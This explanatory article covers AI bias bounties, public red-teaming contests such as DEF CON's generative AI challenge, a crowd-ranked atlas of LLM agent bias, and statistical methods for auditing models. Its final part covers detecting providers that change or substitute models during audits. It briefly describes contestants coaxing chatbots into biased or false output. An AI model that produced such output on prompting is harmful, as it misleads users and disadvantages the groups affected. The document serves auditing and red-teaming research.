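*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes a bias bounty in which each entry needed a written account of the harm, code that reproduced it, and the entrant's estimate of its score. Four judges gave more points for harms from natural pictures than for harms that required a doctored one. They then raised the score if the harm was severe or likely, or if it affected many people. The prizes totaled $7,000, including $3,500 for the winner.

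Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* lists what the entrants found. The winner altered faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The second-placed entry found that the model rarely picked people with white hair, which supports the winner's finding on age. Others showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin, and English over Arabic script in memes. In a week, the public found several kinds of bias that Twitter had not tested for, since its own tests had looked only at race and gender.

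Kucenko and colleagues report several criticisms of Twitter's contest by the Algorithmic Justice League, a US campaign group. The contest gave extra points for harms that affect many people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, and it paid nothing to the users who had first raised the problem. It also took little risk, since it had already published the model's flaws and partly retired it. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, argued that the contest mostly showed how powerless regulators were. The criticism seems fair, because a company that chooses which systems outsiders can test can leave out its riskiest ones.

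Bounties were still rare in November 2024, when Kucenko and colleagues searched for them and found five programmes, all run by US organisations. The US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in an open-source language model. The non-profit Humane Intelligence gave entrants datasets instead of models, which helps find gaps in data but does not test a deployed system.

### Public red-teaming contests

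Humane Intelligence also helped organise a much larger event at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations across 21 challenges.

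KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that contestants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. Point values like these influence which failures contestants look for. If the organisers receive twice as many examples of bias as of false claims, the reason may be that bias earned more points.

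Organisers of later contests asked for better evidence. In 2024, DEF CON's organisers wanted flaws that were not mentioned in the model card, a developer's summary of what a model should do. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, explains that the aim was to find major flaws rather than one-off tricks. Humane Intelligence and NIST also ran a contest on AI office software that year, whose online first round was open to people across the US, according to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024).

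By 2026 some contests had moved to Zindi, a website for data-science competitions. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks on language models in a month, competing for $5,000 in prizes. Four days after the start, Zindi changed the scoring so that repeated attacks would no longer raise an entrant's score, and began checking more strictly that other people could reproduce the replies. The number of submissions in the first few days would therefore have been a poor measure of how many distinct failures people had found.

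Humane Intelligence has also used the site for a bounty on gaps in digital maps of the United States. Entrants compare the maps with public records of roads and buildings, then check whether the gaps fall mostly in tribal areas or places at risk from fire and heat. Zindi says software scores every submission. This makes judging cheaper and more consistent, but submissions that identify a kind of harm the software's designers did not foresee may score low.

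### From a hunch to a report

People who notice something odd often don't know what to do next. One early aid was ImageNet Roulette, a website where anyone could upload a picture and see how a model trained on a widely used image collection labelled it. Shen and colleagues note that its makers, an artist and a researcher, let users choose their own pictures, and that users compared results on social media.

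*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer tools that give users more guidance. WeAudit helps people document harms they see in AI image generators and turn them into reports for developers. PHAWM provides methods and software for people without AI expertise to test both generative and predictive AI systems.

A useful report includes the exact input and output, the time, the product and its settings, the number of attempts the user made, and a sentence on who would be harmed and how. The number of attempts matters because a screenshot of the system calling a nurse "he" would look the same whether it happened on the first try or once in 60 tries, even though those are very different systems.

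### An atlas of 506 cases

Finding failures and ranking them are separate tasks. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search for failures and asked the public to rank them.

The researchers wanted to look beyond hiring and other well-studied decisions, so they started with a US government survey of how people spend their time. They took 268 activities, from caring for a sick child to watching a fishing tournament, and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, the model GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices. It then invented 20 people from each group and chose an action for each of them. The researchers measured the gap between the groups for which the model chose an action most and least often.

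In one situation, a person with a spreading rash can book a clinic visit through an app or phone a smaller clinic. GPT-5.4 had 90% of its Asian characters use the app, but none of its Native American or Pacific Islander characters. In another, 25% of very conservative characters answered a census online, compared with 100% of the other characters. In nearly half of the final cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

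The researchers kept a case if its gap was statistically significant. If it wasn't, GPT-5.4 wrote a new situation for the same activity and tried again. Two researchers then removed cases that made no sense or whose wording revealed the characteristic being tested, which left 506 cases.

### Why 506 out of 804 is not a rate

Alexander and colleagues warn against dividing 506 by 804 and concluding that agents show bias in 63% of everyday activities, because their method deliberately searched for gaps.

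Repeated attempts produce some false alarms. The paper's main text describes up to three retries after a failure, but its appendix describes up to three attempts in total. If the groups never differed, three attempts at the usual 5% threshold would produce a significant gap in up to 14% of pairings, or about 115. That is far fewer than 506, so chance can't explain most of the atlas.

A search also exaggerates real gaps. Suppose one in ten of the decisions people face in each activity would produce a gap. Three random attempts per activity would find at least one such decision in 27% of activities. The real search was not random, because the instructions asked for situations where the model's stereotypes could surface, and each retry asked for a bigger difference. To estimate a rate, a tester would need to sample decisions people actually hand to AI agents, test each one once, and count those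 that show no gap.

The atlas also doesn't show how an agent would treat a real user. The characters were not matched pairs, because GPT-5.4 gave each one a different personality and wrote it with the question behind the decision in view. So the stereotype may have entered when the model wrote the character, before it made any choice. When the researchers gave 306 of the cases to models from Google and Alibaba, the groups came out in a similar order more than 90% of the time. That agreement is impressive, but it is weaker evidence because those models were playing characters that GPT-5.4 had written.

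### What people chose to prioritise

Alexander and colleagues then showed the same 306 cases to 500 US adults recruited through Prolific. Each person saw two cases at a time and picked the one that more deserved a review for bias. Of the participants, 199 made 10 choices each and 301 made 20, for 8,010 in total. The researchers used these choices to rank the cases with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Arena uses.

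When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Their combined choices still contained some information. The ranking placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, while randomly shuffled choices produced about 17 such cases in total. The order of most of the other 236 cases means little.

In the top-ranked case, about people waiting for a job interview, 65% of Pacific Islander characters joined a conversation and no white or Asian characters did. The lowest-ranked case was about whether to read a child an extra page at bedtime. People gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases where everyone in a group acted the same way. The area of life explained only 6% of the variation in priority, and a bigger gap between groups raised a case's priority only when the groups were political.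 Testers who rank problems by the size of the gap may therefore produce a different list from the public's.

Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity. In one, all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, but the case ranked 276th out of 306.

The written explanations suggest one reason. Although the instructions said that the choices came from AI characters, many participants read them as claims about real people, and some dismissed a gap because it seemed realistic. In one case, 80% of female characters and 15% of male ones set off a siren when a stranger tried their door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought that it "definitely fits". Some people also objected to gaps that contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called a child's carer more often than female ones did,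 one participant thought the figures must be wrong because they believed women are more attentive to children.

Only 13 of the 451 usable explanations defended a gap with a stereotype, and 9 rejected one because it went against a stereotype. The explanations came from 88 people, too few to establish how often the public reasons this way, but they show that a crowd can pass over a biased result because the bias is familiar.

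### Crowds and experts

The best argument for crowds is that they include people who know things the testers don't. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. After launch, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Twitter's bounty likewise turned up problems with age, disability and Arabic script.

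Experts are better at applying the same standard to every case. Two raters in the atlas study scored how serious each decision was, and their scores never differed by more than one point. This is easier than agreeing on which case to choose from a pair, but the contrast with 52.9% is still large.

Experts can also cover a subject evenly, whereas volunteers examine what interests them. In January 2019, more than a year before the dispute over race, a Twitter user pointed out a preview that cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men, and hardly anyone joined in.

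Crowds can also trust a system too much. Rezk and colleagues asked 21 people to examine two search engines, one that matched keywords and a more sophisticated one that interpreted meaning. Participants raised concerns that standard accuracy scores leave out, such as who gets represented in the results. But they came to trust the more sophisticated engine, and some then failed to notice that the researchers had tampered with its results. The study had no comparison group of experts, who might have missed the tampering too.

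In the Twitter case, the company's first test missed the racial bias, users spotted it but exaggerated it, and a larger test then measured it. It makes sense for testers of other systems to use the public to decide what to measure, making sure to include people from the groups a failure would affect, and then to measure it with a controlled test.

### Turning a report into a controlled test

At the 2023 red-teaming challenge, testers got a chatbot to speculate that a job candidate would have weaker interpersonal skills because of the candidate's name, according to Tech Newsday's *AI chatbots go haywire at security competition* (2023). An employer who uses a chatbot to compare applicants would want to know whether this happens in normal use.

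The tester should first resend the original prompt word for word, perhaps 20 times in separate sessions. If the answer never recurs, it may be rare, or the provider may have changed the model.

The tester should next check whether the chatbot stereotypes people without being asked to. Contestants earned points for producing bias, so the prompt may have asked the chatbot to guess a person's character from a name. A recruiter is more likely to paste in a résumé and ask for a rating. The tester should write both versions of the prompt, because a chatbot that stereotypes only when asked is a smaller problem for applicants.

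The tester then creates matched pairs. They might write 40 new résumés and give each one ten pairs of names, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, for a total of 400 pairs. The chatbot rates each candidate's interpersonal skills from 1 to 10 in a separate session. The tester decides in advance to measure the share of pairs in which the Black name gets the lower rating and the share in which the white name does.

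This count should exclude the original résumé, since people noticed it only because it produced a bad answer. Suppose the chatbot gives a low rating at random to 1 candidate in 20, whatever the name. If 300 contestants each try one Black name, about 15 will see a low rating and may report it as racism. Testing the same prompts again would mix those chance results with new evidence, while testing new résumés would show no gap between names.

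Suppose the recruiter's version gives the Black name a lower rating in 60 of the 400 pairs (15%) and the white name a lower rating in 20 (5%), with equal ratings in the rest. If the provocative version gives 55% and 5%, most of the 50-point gap the contestants saw came from the way they asked, but applicants would still face a gap of 10 percentage points. The tester can also test explanations that users suggest, as Twitter's users did with the ties. For example, adding white names as rare as the Black names would show whether the chatbot marks down unfamiliar names in general.

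## Working out how many tests are needed and what they show

The follow-up test of the chatbot used 400 matched pairs, which is enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. But chance alone could move the result by about 4 points either way, so it would usually miss a gap of 1 point. A tester who wants to detect small gaps has to work out beforehand how many pairs to send.

### One model's results, step by step

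Gao and colleagues published enough detail to follow the calculation from start to finish. In their hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs.

| | Black name passed | Black name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White name passed | about 21,200 | 953 |
| White name rejected | 443 | about 1,500 |

The audit gives the two counts of discordant pairs. The other two figures are estimates from the model's overall pass rate of 91%.

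The gap between the two pass rates is

(21,200 + 953) / 24,024 − (21,200 + 443) / 24,024 = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with matching decisions, including the 21,200 in which both applicants passed, cancel out and count only towards the total. Only discordant pairs, in which the decisions differ, provide information about the gap. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) uses the same algebra for listening experiments.

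The next step is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error that chance introduces. If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts and *n* is the number of pairs, then

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(1,396 − 10.8) / 24,024 = 0.155 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 1.82 to 2.43 points. If someone repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

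*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favour each. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 510² / 1,396 = 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 leaves no real doubt that the names mattered.

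Some versions of the test subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. Gao and colleagues used this correction, which hardly changes their result, but it can matter in a small study. If 14 pairs favour the white name and 5 the Black name, the plain statistic is 4.3, which is significant, and the corrected one is 3.4, which isn't. Düvel and Kopiez recommend an exact calculation instead, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that both the exact and the corrected versions miss more real differences than the plain one. The tester should choose a version before seeing the counts.

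Pairing also greatly reduces the number of applicants needed. If Gao and colleagues had put white names on one set of applicants and Black names on a different set, the standard error would have been about 0.26 points, and they would have needed nearly three times as many applicants to match the 0.155 they got with pairing.

When a system gives scores instead of decisions, the tester subtracts one score from the other within each pair. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √*n*. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions.

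### Planning the number of pairs

To plan a study, the tester chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. The usual choice is 80% power with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *d* is the share of pairs that will be discordant and *g* is the gap, both as fractions, the number of pairs needed is

*n* = [(1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²)) / *g*]²

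The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula dates from 1987, and Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives code for it. 5.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,550 pairs, or 9,100 probes.

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 5.8% are discordant | Pairs needed if 12% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,140 | 2,350 |
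| 1 point | 4,550 | 9,420 |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 37,700 |
| 0.25 points | 72,800 | 150,700 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed, and doubling the share of discordant pairs roughly doubles that number. For small gaps, *n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / *g*² gives nearly the same answers. These figures are approximate, and methods differ: Düvel and Kopiez compared four on one planning problem and got answers from 269 to 299 pairs.

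Nobody knows *d* before the study. A pilot helps, but if 12 of its 200 pairs are discordant, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. It is safer to plan for a figure near the top of that range.

### Repeated answers

Sending each probe several times averages out some of the noise from unstable answers, but it doesn't reduce the differences between résumés.

Suppose 5.8% of pairs are discordant, and 4% would be discordant even if the two résumés were identical. The variance in each pair's result is then roughly 0.058, of which about 0.040 comes from unstable answers and 0.018 from differences between pairs. Running every probe five times reduces the variance to 0.018 + 0.040 / 5 = 0.026. Detecting a 1-point gap would then take about 2,040 pairs instead of 4,550, but the number of probes would rise from about 9,100 to 20,400.

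New pairs are therefore a better use of probes than repeats. Repeats make sense when the tester can easily run more probes but good base cases are hard to write, or when the tester wants to know how unstable the system is. Either way, the tester should average the runs for each pair before calculating the standard error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating five runs as five independent pairs makes the error look too small.

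### Clusters of similar pairs

Pairs that share a base case or a job advert may also give similar results. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 adverts at random from their list, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this range was 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the simple formula gave, so the clustering made almost no difference.

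Other tests are less fortunate. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of pairs needed:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of pairs in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools with 13 repeats of each task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, 13 repeats gave about as much information as one.

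Suppose a tester writes 50 base résumés and gives each one 20 pairs of names, making 1,000 pairs. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 208 independent pairs. Adding more names to the same 50 résumés could never raise that figure above 250, so a tester who needs more would have to write more résumés.

Durkalski and colleagues' version of McNemar's test allows for clusters. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it because each patient and relative in the study answered several questions. In a hiring test, each base case is a cluster. For each one, the tester subtracts the number of pairs that favour the Black name from the number that favour the white name, then divides by the total number of pairs in the cluster. To get the test statistic, the tester adds up the results for all the base cases,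 squares the total, and divides it by the sum of the squared results.

In a hypothetical test with ten base cases of ten pairs each, one résumé produces eight pairs that favour the white name, and no other pair is discordant. The ordinary statistic is 8² / 8 = 8, which looks like strong evidence of discrimination. The adjusted statistic is 0.8² / 0.8² = 1, well short of significance, because all the evidence comes from one résumé.

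Names can form clusters too, if the same few appear in hundreds of pairs. Similar errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a supposed 95% interval will contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

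### Testing many models or groups

A tester who checks 14 fair models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. For 14 models, a result counts as significant only if its *p*-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no gap) is below 0.0036. Two of the models that seemed to favour Black names in Gao and colleagues' audit, Grok-4.1-fast (*p* = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (*p* = 0.041), do not meet this threshold.

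The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. The tester ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/14 of 0.05, the second with 2/14, and so on. The largest *p*-value below its limit counts as a finding, along with every smaller one. Eight of the 14 models have tiny *p*-values. Grok is ninth, with 0.019, which is below its limit of 0.032. Gemini is tenth, with 0.041, which is just above its limit of 0.036. So this procedure keeps Grok and drops Gemini.

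Bonferroni is the better choice for a tester who plans to accuse a named company, since one false accusation does a lot of damage. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which models to examine further, because it misses fewer real gaps. Both require the tester to count every comparison, including those that found no gap. Bonferroni also needs more data: correcting for 14 models raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 1-point gap from 4,550 to about 8,200 per model.

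Studying intersecting groups, such as Black women or Asian men, requires even more pairs. If a tester splits 4,550 pairs evenly between ten such groups, each gets 455, which is enough to detect a gap of about 3 points but not 1. Comparing the gap for Black women with the gap for Black men requires a larger sample, because both estimates contain error. Detecting a 1-point difference between the two gaps takes about 18,200 pairs in total, four times as many as detecting a single 1-point gap. It is usually best to name two or three intersecting groups in advance, give them enough pairs, and treat any gaps found in the others as leads for another study.

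### When there is no significant gap

Four models in the hiring audit showed no significant racial gap. This alone does not show that they treat Black and white names alike, because a small enough test will find no significant gap in almost any model. Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs, and the model favours the white name in 4 and the Black name in 2. McNemar's statistic is only 0.67, which is not significant, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.8 to +6.8 points. The result is consistent with a fair system and also with one that passes Black applicants 6 points less often.

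*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an *equivalence test* for this problem. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. Two calculations, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin. If both rule it out at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly.

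Applying this to the counts for the four models gives the following results. Negative gaps favour Black names.

| Model | Gap, in points | 90% interval | Within ±1 point? | Within ±0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −0.68 to −0.02 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.37 to +0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.52 to +0.20 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.43 to +0.15 | Yes | Yes |

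All four models pass with a margin of 1 point, so if that margin is reasonable, "no gap of practical size" is a fair description. With a margin of half a point, two of them fail. Llama and GPT-oss have the same gap, but GPT-oss has a wider interval because it had three times as many discordant pairs.

The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because afterward it is always possible to choose one wide enough for the system to pass. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) did not widen its margin to turn a near miss into a pass. One of its comparisons had a margin of ±0.3 on a five-point scale and a 90% interval from −0.3006 to +0.0506. The interval extended 0.0006 points beyond the margin, and the study did not claim equivalence.

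*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to cost less to run, was as good as the original. None had stated in advance a numerical margin for what would count as equally good. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145 it answered a different set of questions correctly.

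Showing that a gap is small takes about as many pairs as detecting one. If the true gap is zero, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / margin²

With 5.8% discordant pairs, a margin of 1 point requires about 4,970 pairs, and a margin of half a point requires about 19,900. The tester needs more if the true gap is not quite zero. Singh's tables use 0.84 in place of 1.282 and so give too few items. The power formula in *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) shows that, with 0.84, a fair system has only about a 60% chance of passing. One of Singh's examples should require about 3,780 items instead of 2,730.

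### How many people a small gap affects

A large study can detect gaps too small to matter, so a significant result doesn't by itself show that a problem is serious. Gemma-4-31B, another model in the hiring audit, favoured Black names by 0.67 points. This gap remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, but its 90% interval, 0.51 to 0.83 points, lies entirely within a margin of 1 point. The gap is almost certainly both real and smaller than 1 point.

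Whether it matters depends partly on how many decisions the system makes:

people affected = gap × number of applicants in the disadvantaged group

An employer with 300 white applicants a year would turn away about two more of them than if they had Black names. A hiring platform that used the same model for a million white applicants would turn away 6,700 more. For every 100,000 Black applicants, between 1,820 and 2,430 would lose an interview because of GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, based on the ends of its interval. These figures are rough guides because they assume that real applicants resemble the ones in the test and that their names signal race as clearly.

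The calculation also helps with choosing a margin. On a platform with a million applicants from the disadvantaged group, even a 1-point margin means treating up to 10,000 lost interviews as too few to matter. The tester of a widely used product should probably choose a smaller margin, which requires a larger study.

Testers should be wary of defining harm by statistical significance. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked résumés with Black and white men's names. The impact ratio was below the traditional threshold of 0.8 in 55% of the screening scenarios. They also tried a threshold of 0.666, because a split of 20 to 30 is the smallest that is statistically significant when an employer selects 50 people. Only 21% of the scenarios fell below that threshold.

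This kind of threshold changes with the number of people selected. If the employer selected 500 people instead of 50, a split of 228 to 272 would be significant, and the threshold would rise to 0.84. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore count as acceptable at a small employer but as discrimination at a large one, although each rejected applicant is equally badly off in both cases.

### Stopping early

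Testers often want to look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary significance test, checking five times at even intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

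*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a test that stays valid however often the tester checks the results. The tester places imaginary bets against the claim that the system is fair. A simple version for matched pairs starts with 50p bet on the system favouring white names and 50p on it favouring Black names. After each discordant pair, the pot for the favoured name grows by 17% and the other shrinks by 17%. If the system is fair, neither pot grows on average, and the chance that their total ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and report a gap as soon as the total reaches £20.

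With GPT-3.5-turbo's counts, the total would typically reach £20 after about 1,300 pairs. A tester who had planned a fixed study to detect a 1-point gap would have sent 4,550. The betting test needs fewer pairs here because the true gap is larger than the tester planned for. If the gap were exactly 1 point, the betting test would typically need about 4,300 pairs, and an unlucky run would need many more.

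Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to testers who also choose what to test next based on earlier answers. Their method looks for any sizeable group of inputs on which a system's accuracy falls below a set level. They tried it on an AI tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated tester learned to focus on the weak categories without being told which they were. In some experiments, about 20 answers were enough to show that a system had a weak spot.

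As with public searches for failures, the results don't show how often the system fails overall. Passing is also weak evidence that a system is reliable if the search was poor. In the simulations, systems with real weak spots often passed when the search method was less capable. Those passes were statistically correct, because a pass means only that this particular search would not find a problem, but a company could easily advertise one as proof that its system is reliable.

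### Choosing the most informative probes

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use a different kind of adaptive search to estimate the size of a gap between two groups. Their method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), is for systems that give scores. The gap is the difference in how well the system ranks people or texts within each group. For a hate-speech filter, the measure for each group is the chance that a hateful comment gets a higher score than a harmless one.

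BAFA trains two small language models to reproduce the answers collected so far, one with the largest gap those answers allow and the other with the smallest. It then queries the inputs on which the two models differ most, adds the answers, and retrains both models. As answers accumulate, the range between the two estimates of the gap narrows.

The researchers tested BAFA on a hate-speech filter that they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks inputs at random but keeps each group's share fixed.

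| System | Average error allowed | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving was largest for the hate-speech filter, which had a gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini is a more realistic test because it is a commercial product that the researchers had not altered. Its gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. BAFA also did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

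Knowing when to stop is the more serious problem. Hartmann and colleagues could tell when the error fell below 0.02 because they already knew the true gap. A real tester would have to rely on BAFA's range, which contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech filter but only 33% to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers attribute the difference to a mismatch between the small imitating models and the much larger system, and they say that in such cases the range is not guaranteed to contain the true gap. Outside testers will usually face the same mismatch.

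BAFA also needs a large pool of inputs whose correct answers and groups are known (about 50,000 in each of these tests), and each run takes four to six hours on a powerful graphics processor. If the system has a cheap API, sending the extra 1,400 queries would be simpler. If testers have to use a chat window limited to 50 queries an hour, BAFA would save them about 28 hours of waiting. Even then, a tester who plans to publish the size of a gap should check it on a random sample, because that sample's margin of error doesn't depend on how well one model imitates another.

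## Checking that the answers are the ones users get

A margin of error allows for chance, but it assumes that every answer came from the same system and that ordinary users would have got the same answers. The provider may break these assumptions by updating the system halfway through the study, serving a cheaper model than the one it named, or giving testers better answers than other users.

### When the system changes during the study

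Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed a lot between August and October 2025 while keeping the same name. An algorithm can also change without notice while a company's academic partners are studying it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook in which this happened.

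An update during a test can make the results show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a tester sends all the white names on Monday and all the Black names on Tuesday, and an overnight update cuts everyone's pass rate from 60% to 52%. The test will show an 8-point racial gap. Sending the two names in each pair within minutes of each other, in random order, mostly prevents this. It doesn't help if the update changes the gap itself, because the study will then average results from two different versions of the system.

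Some providers offer *dated snapshots*, versions of a model with a date in the name that they promise not to change. The same name without the date usually points to the current version. A tester using an API should request the dated version. But a snapshot fixes only the model. The provider can still change the filters around it, and an employer can still change the instructions in its own product. Providers also retire old snapshots, and most users may already have moved to a newer version.

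*Reference probes* can detect changes that a version name doesn't reveal. The tester sends the same set of, say, 100 probes every morning and counts how many decisions differ from the day before. If about 3 usually differ and one morning 15 do, something has probably changed. The set should include borderline cases, since a stricter model will still pass an excellent candidate. After a change, the tester should analyse the earlier and later results separately.

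The non-profit AI Forensics runs a public version of this check on TikTok's research API, which gives approved researchers data about public videos. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that regularly requests the same 10 public videos, all of which the API had failed to return, and posts the results on a dashboard. Most of the videos stayed unavailable over a month, so the fault was not a brief outage. Other researchers can use the dashboard to see whether a problem affects only their own account.

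### When the provider serves a different model

Many companies sell access to models that others developed. A seller can save money by quietly using a smaller or compressed model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this *model substitution* and notes that the motive may be benign, such as making the service more efficient. The substitution still invalidates any test that names the model.

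Partial substitution is harder to notice. Suppose the named model has a gap of 2 percentage points and a cheaper one has a gap of 8. If the seller sends a random 10% of requests to the cheaper model, the tester will measure a gap of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points. In 18% of the matched pairs, different models will judge the two applicants, which may add discordant pairs unrelated to names.

If the model's weights are public, testers can run their own copy and compare its answers with those from the seller's API. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one way to do this. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the API and many from the local copy, scores every answer, and records where the API's answer ranks. If both sources run the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts, about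 10 should fall in the top tenth. If 25 do, the sources probably differ. The method uses few paid requests, and its prompts are meant to look like ordinary traffic so that the seller can't single them out.

A test like this can also wrongly flag honest sellers. The same model may give slightly different answers on different hardware or software settings, so the tester must check whether the differences are larger than these legitimate ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for this problem. It uses a local copy of the model to estimate how likely the model would be to produce each of the seller's answers, and looks for too many very unlikely ones. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary services run by honest providers. With a few hundred requests that cost cents, it could also detect a seller that replaced the model in only 10% of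 requests.

Neither method works for a model whose weights are secret. A tester can still compare answers from two sellers of the same model, or from one seller at two different times. Suppose a screening model can answer "pass", "reject" or "refer to a recruiter", and the tester randomly splits 400 different résumés between two sellers.

| | Pass | Reject | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
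| Seller B | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The sellers' pass rates are identical, but their rejection and referral rates differ. If the sellers were the same, we would expect each to reject about 50 and refer about 50. The *chi-squared statistic* adds up the squared differences from those expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Here it is 4 × 10² / 50 = 8. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large only about 2% of the time. The test shows that the sellers differ, but not which one is serving the wrong model.

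### Meta's ad library and the Japanese regulators

Changes and substitutions usually affect everyone who uses the service, but a provider can also act on what it knows about the tester. The best-documented case comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in December 2025, in a report republished by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

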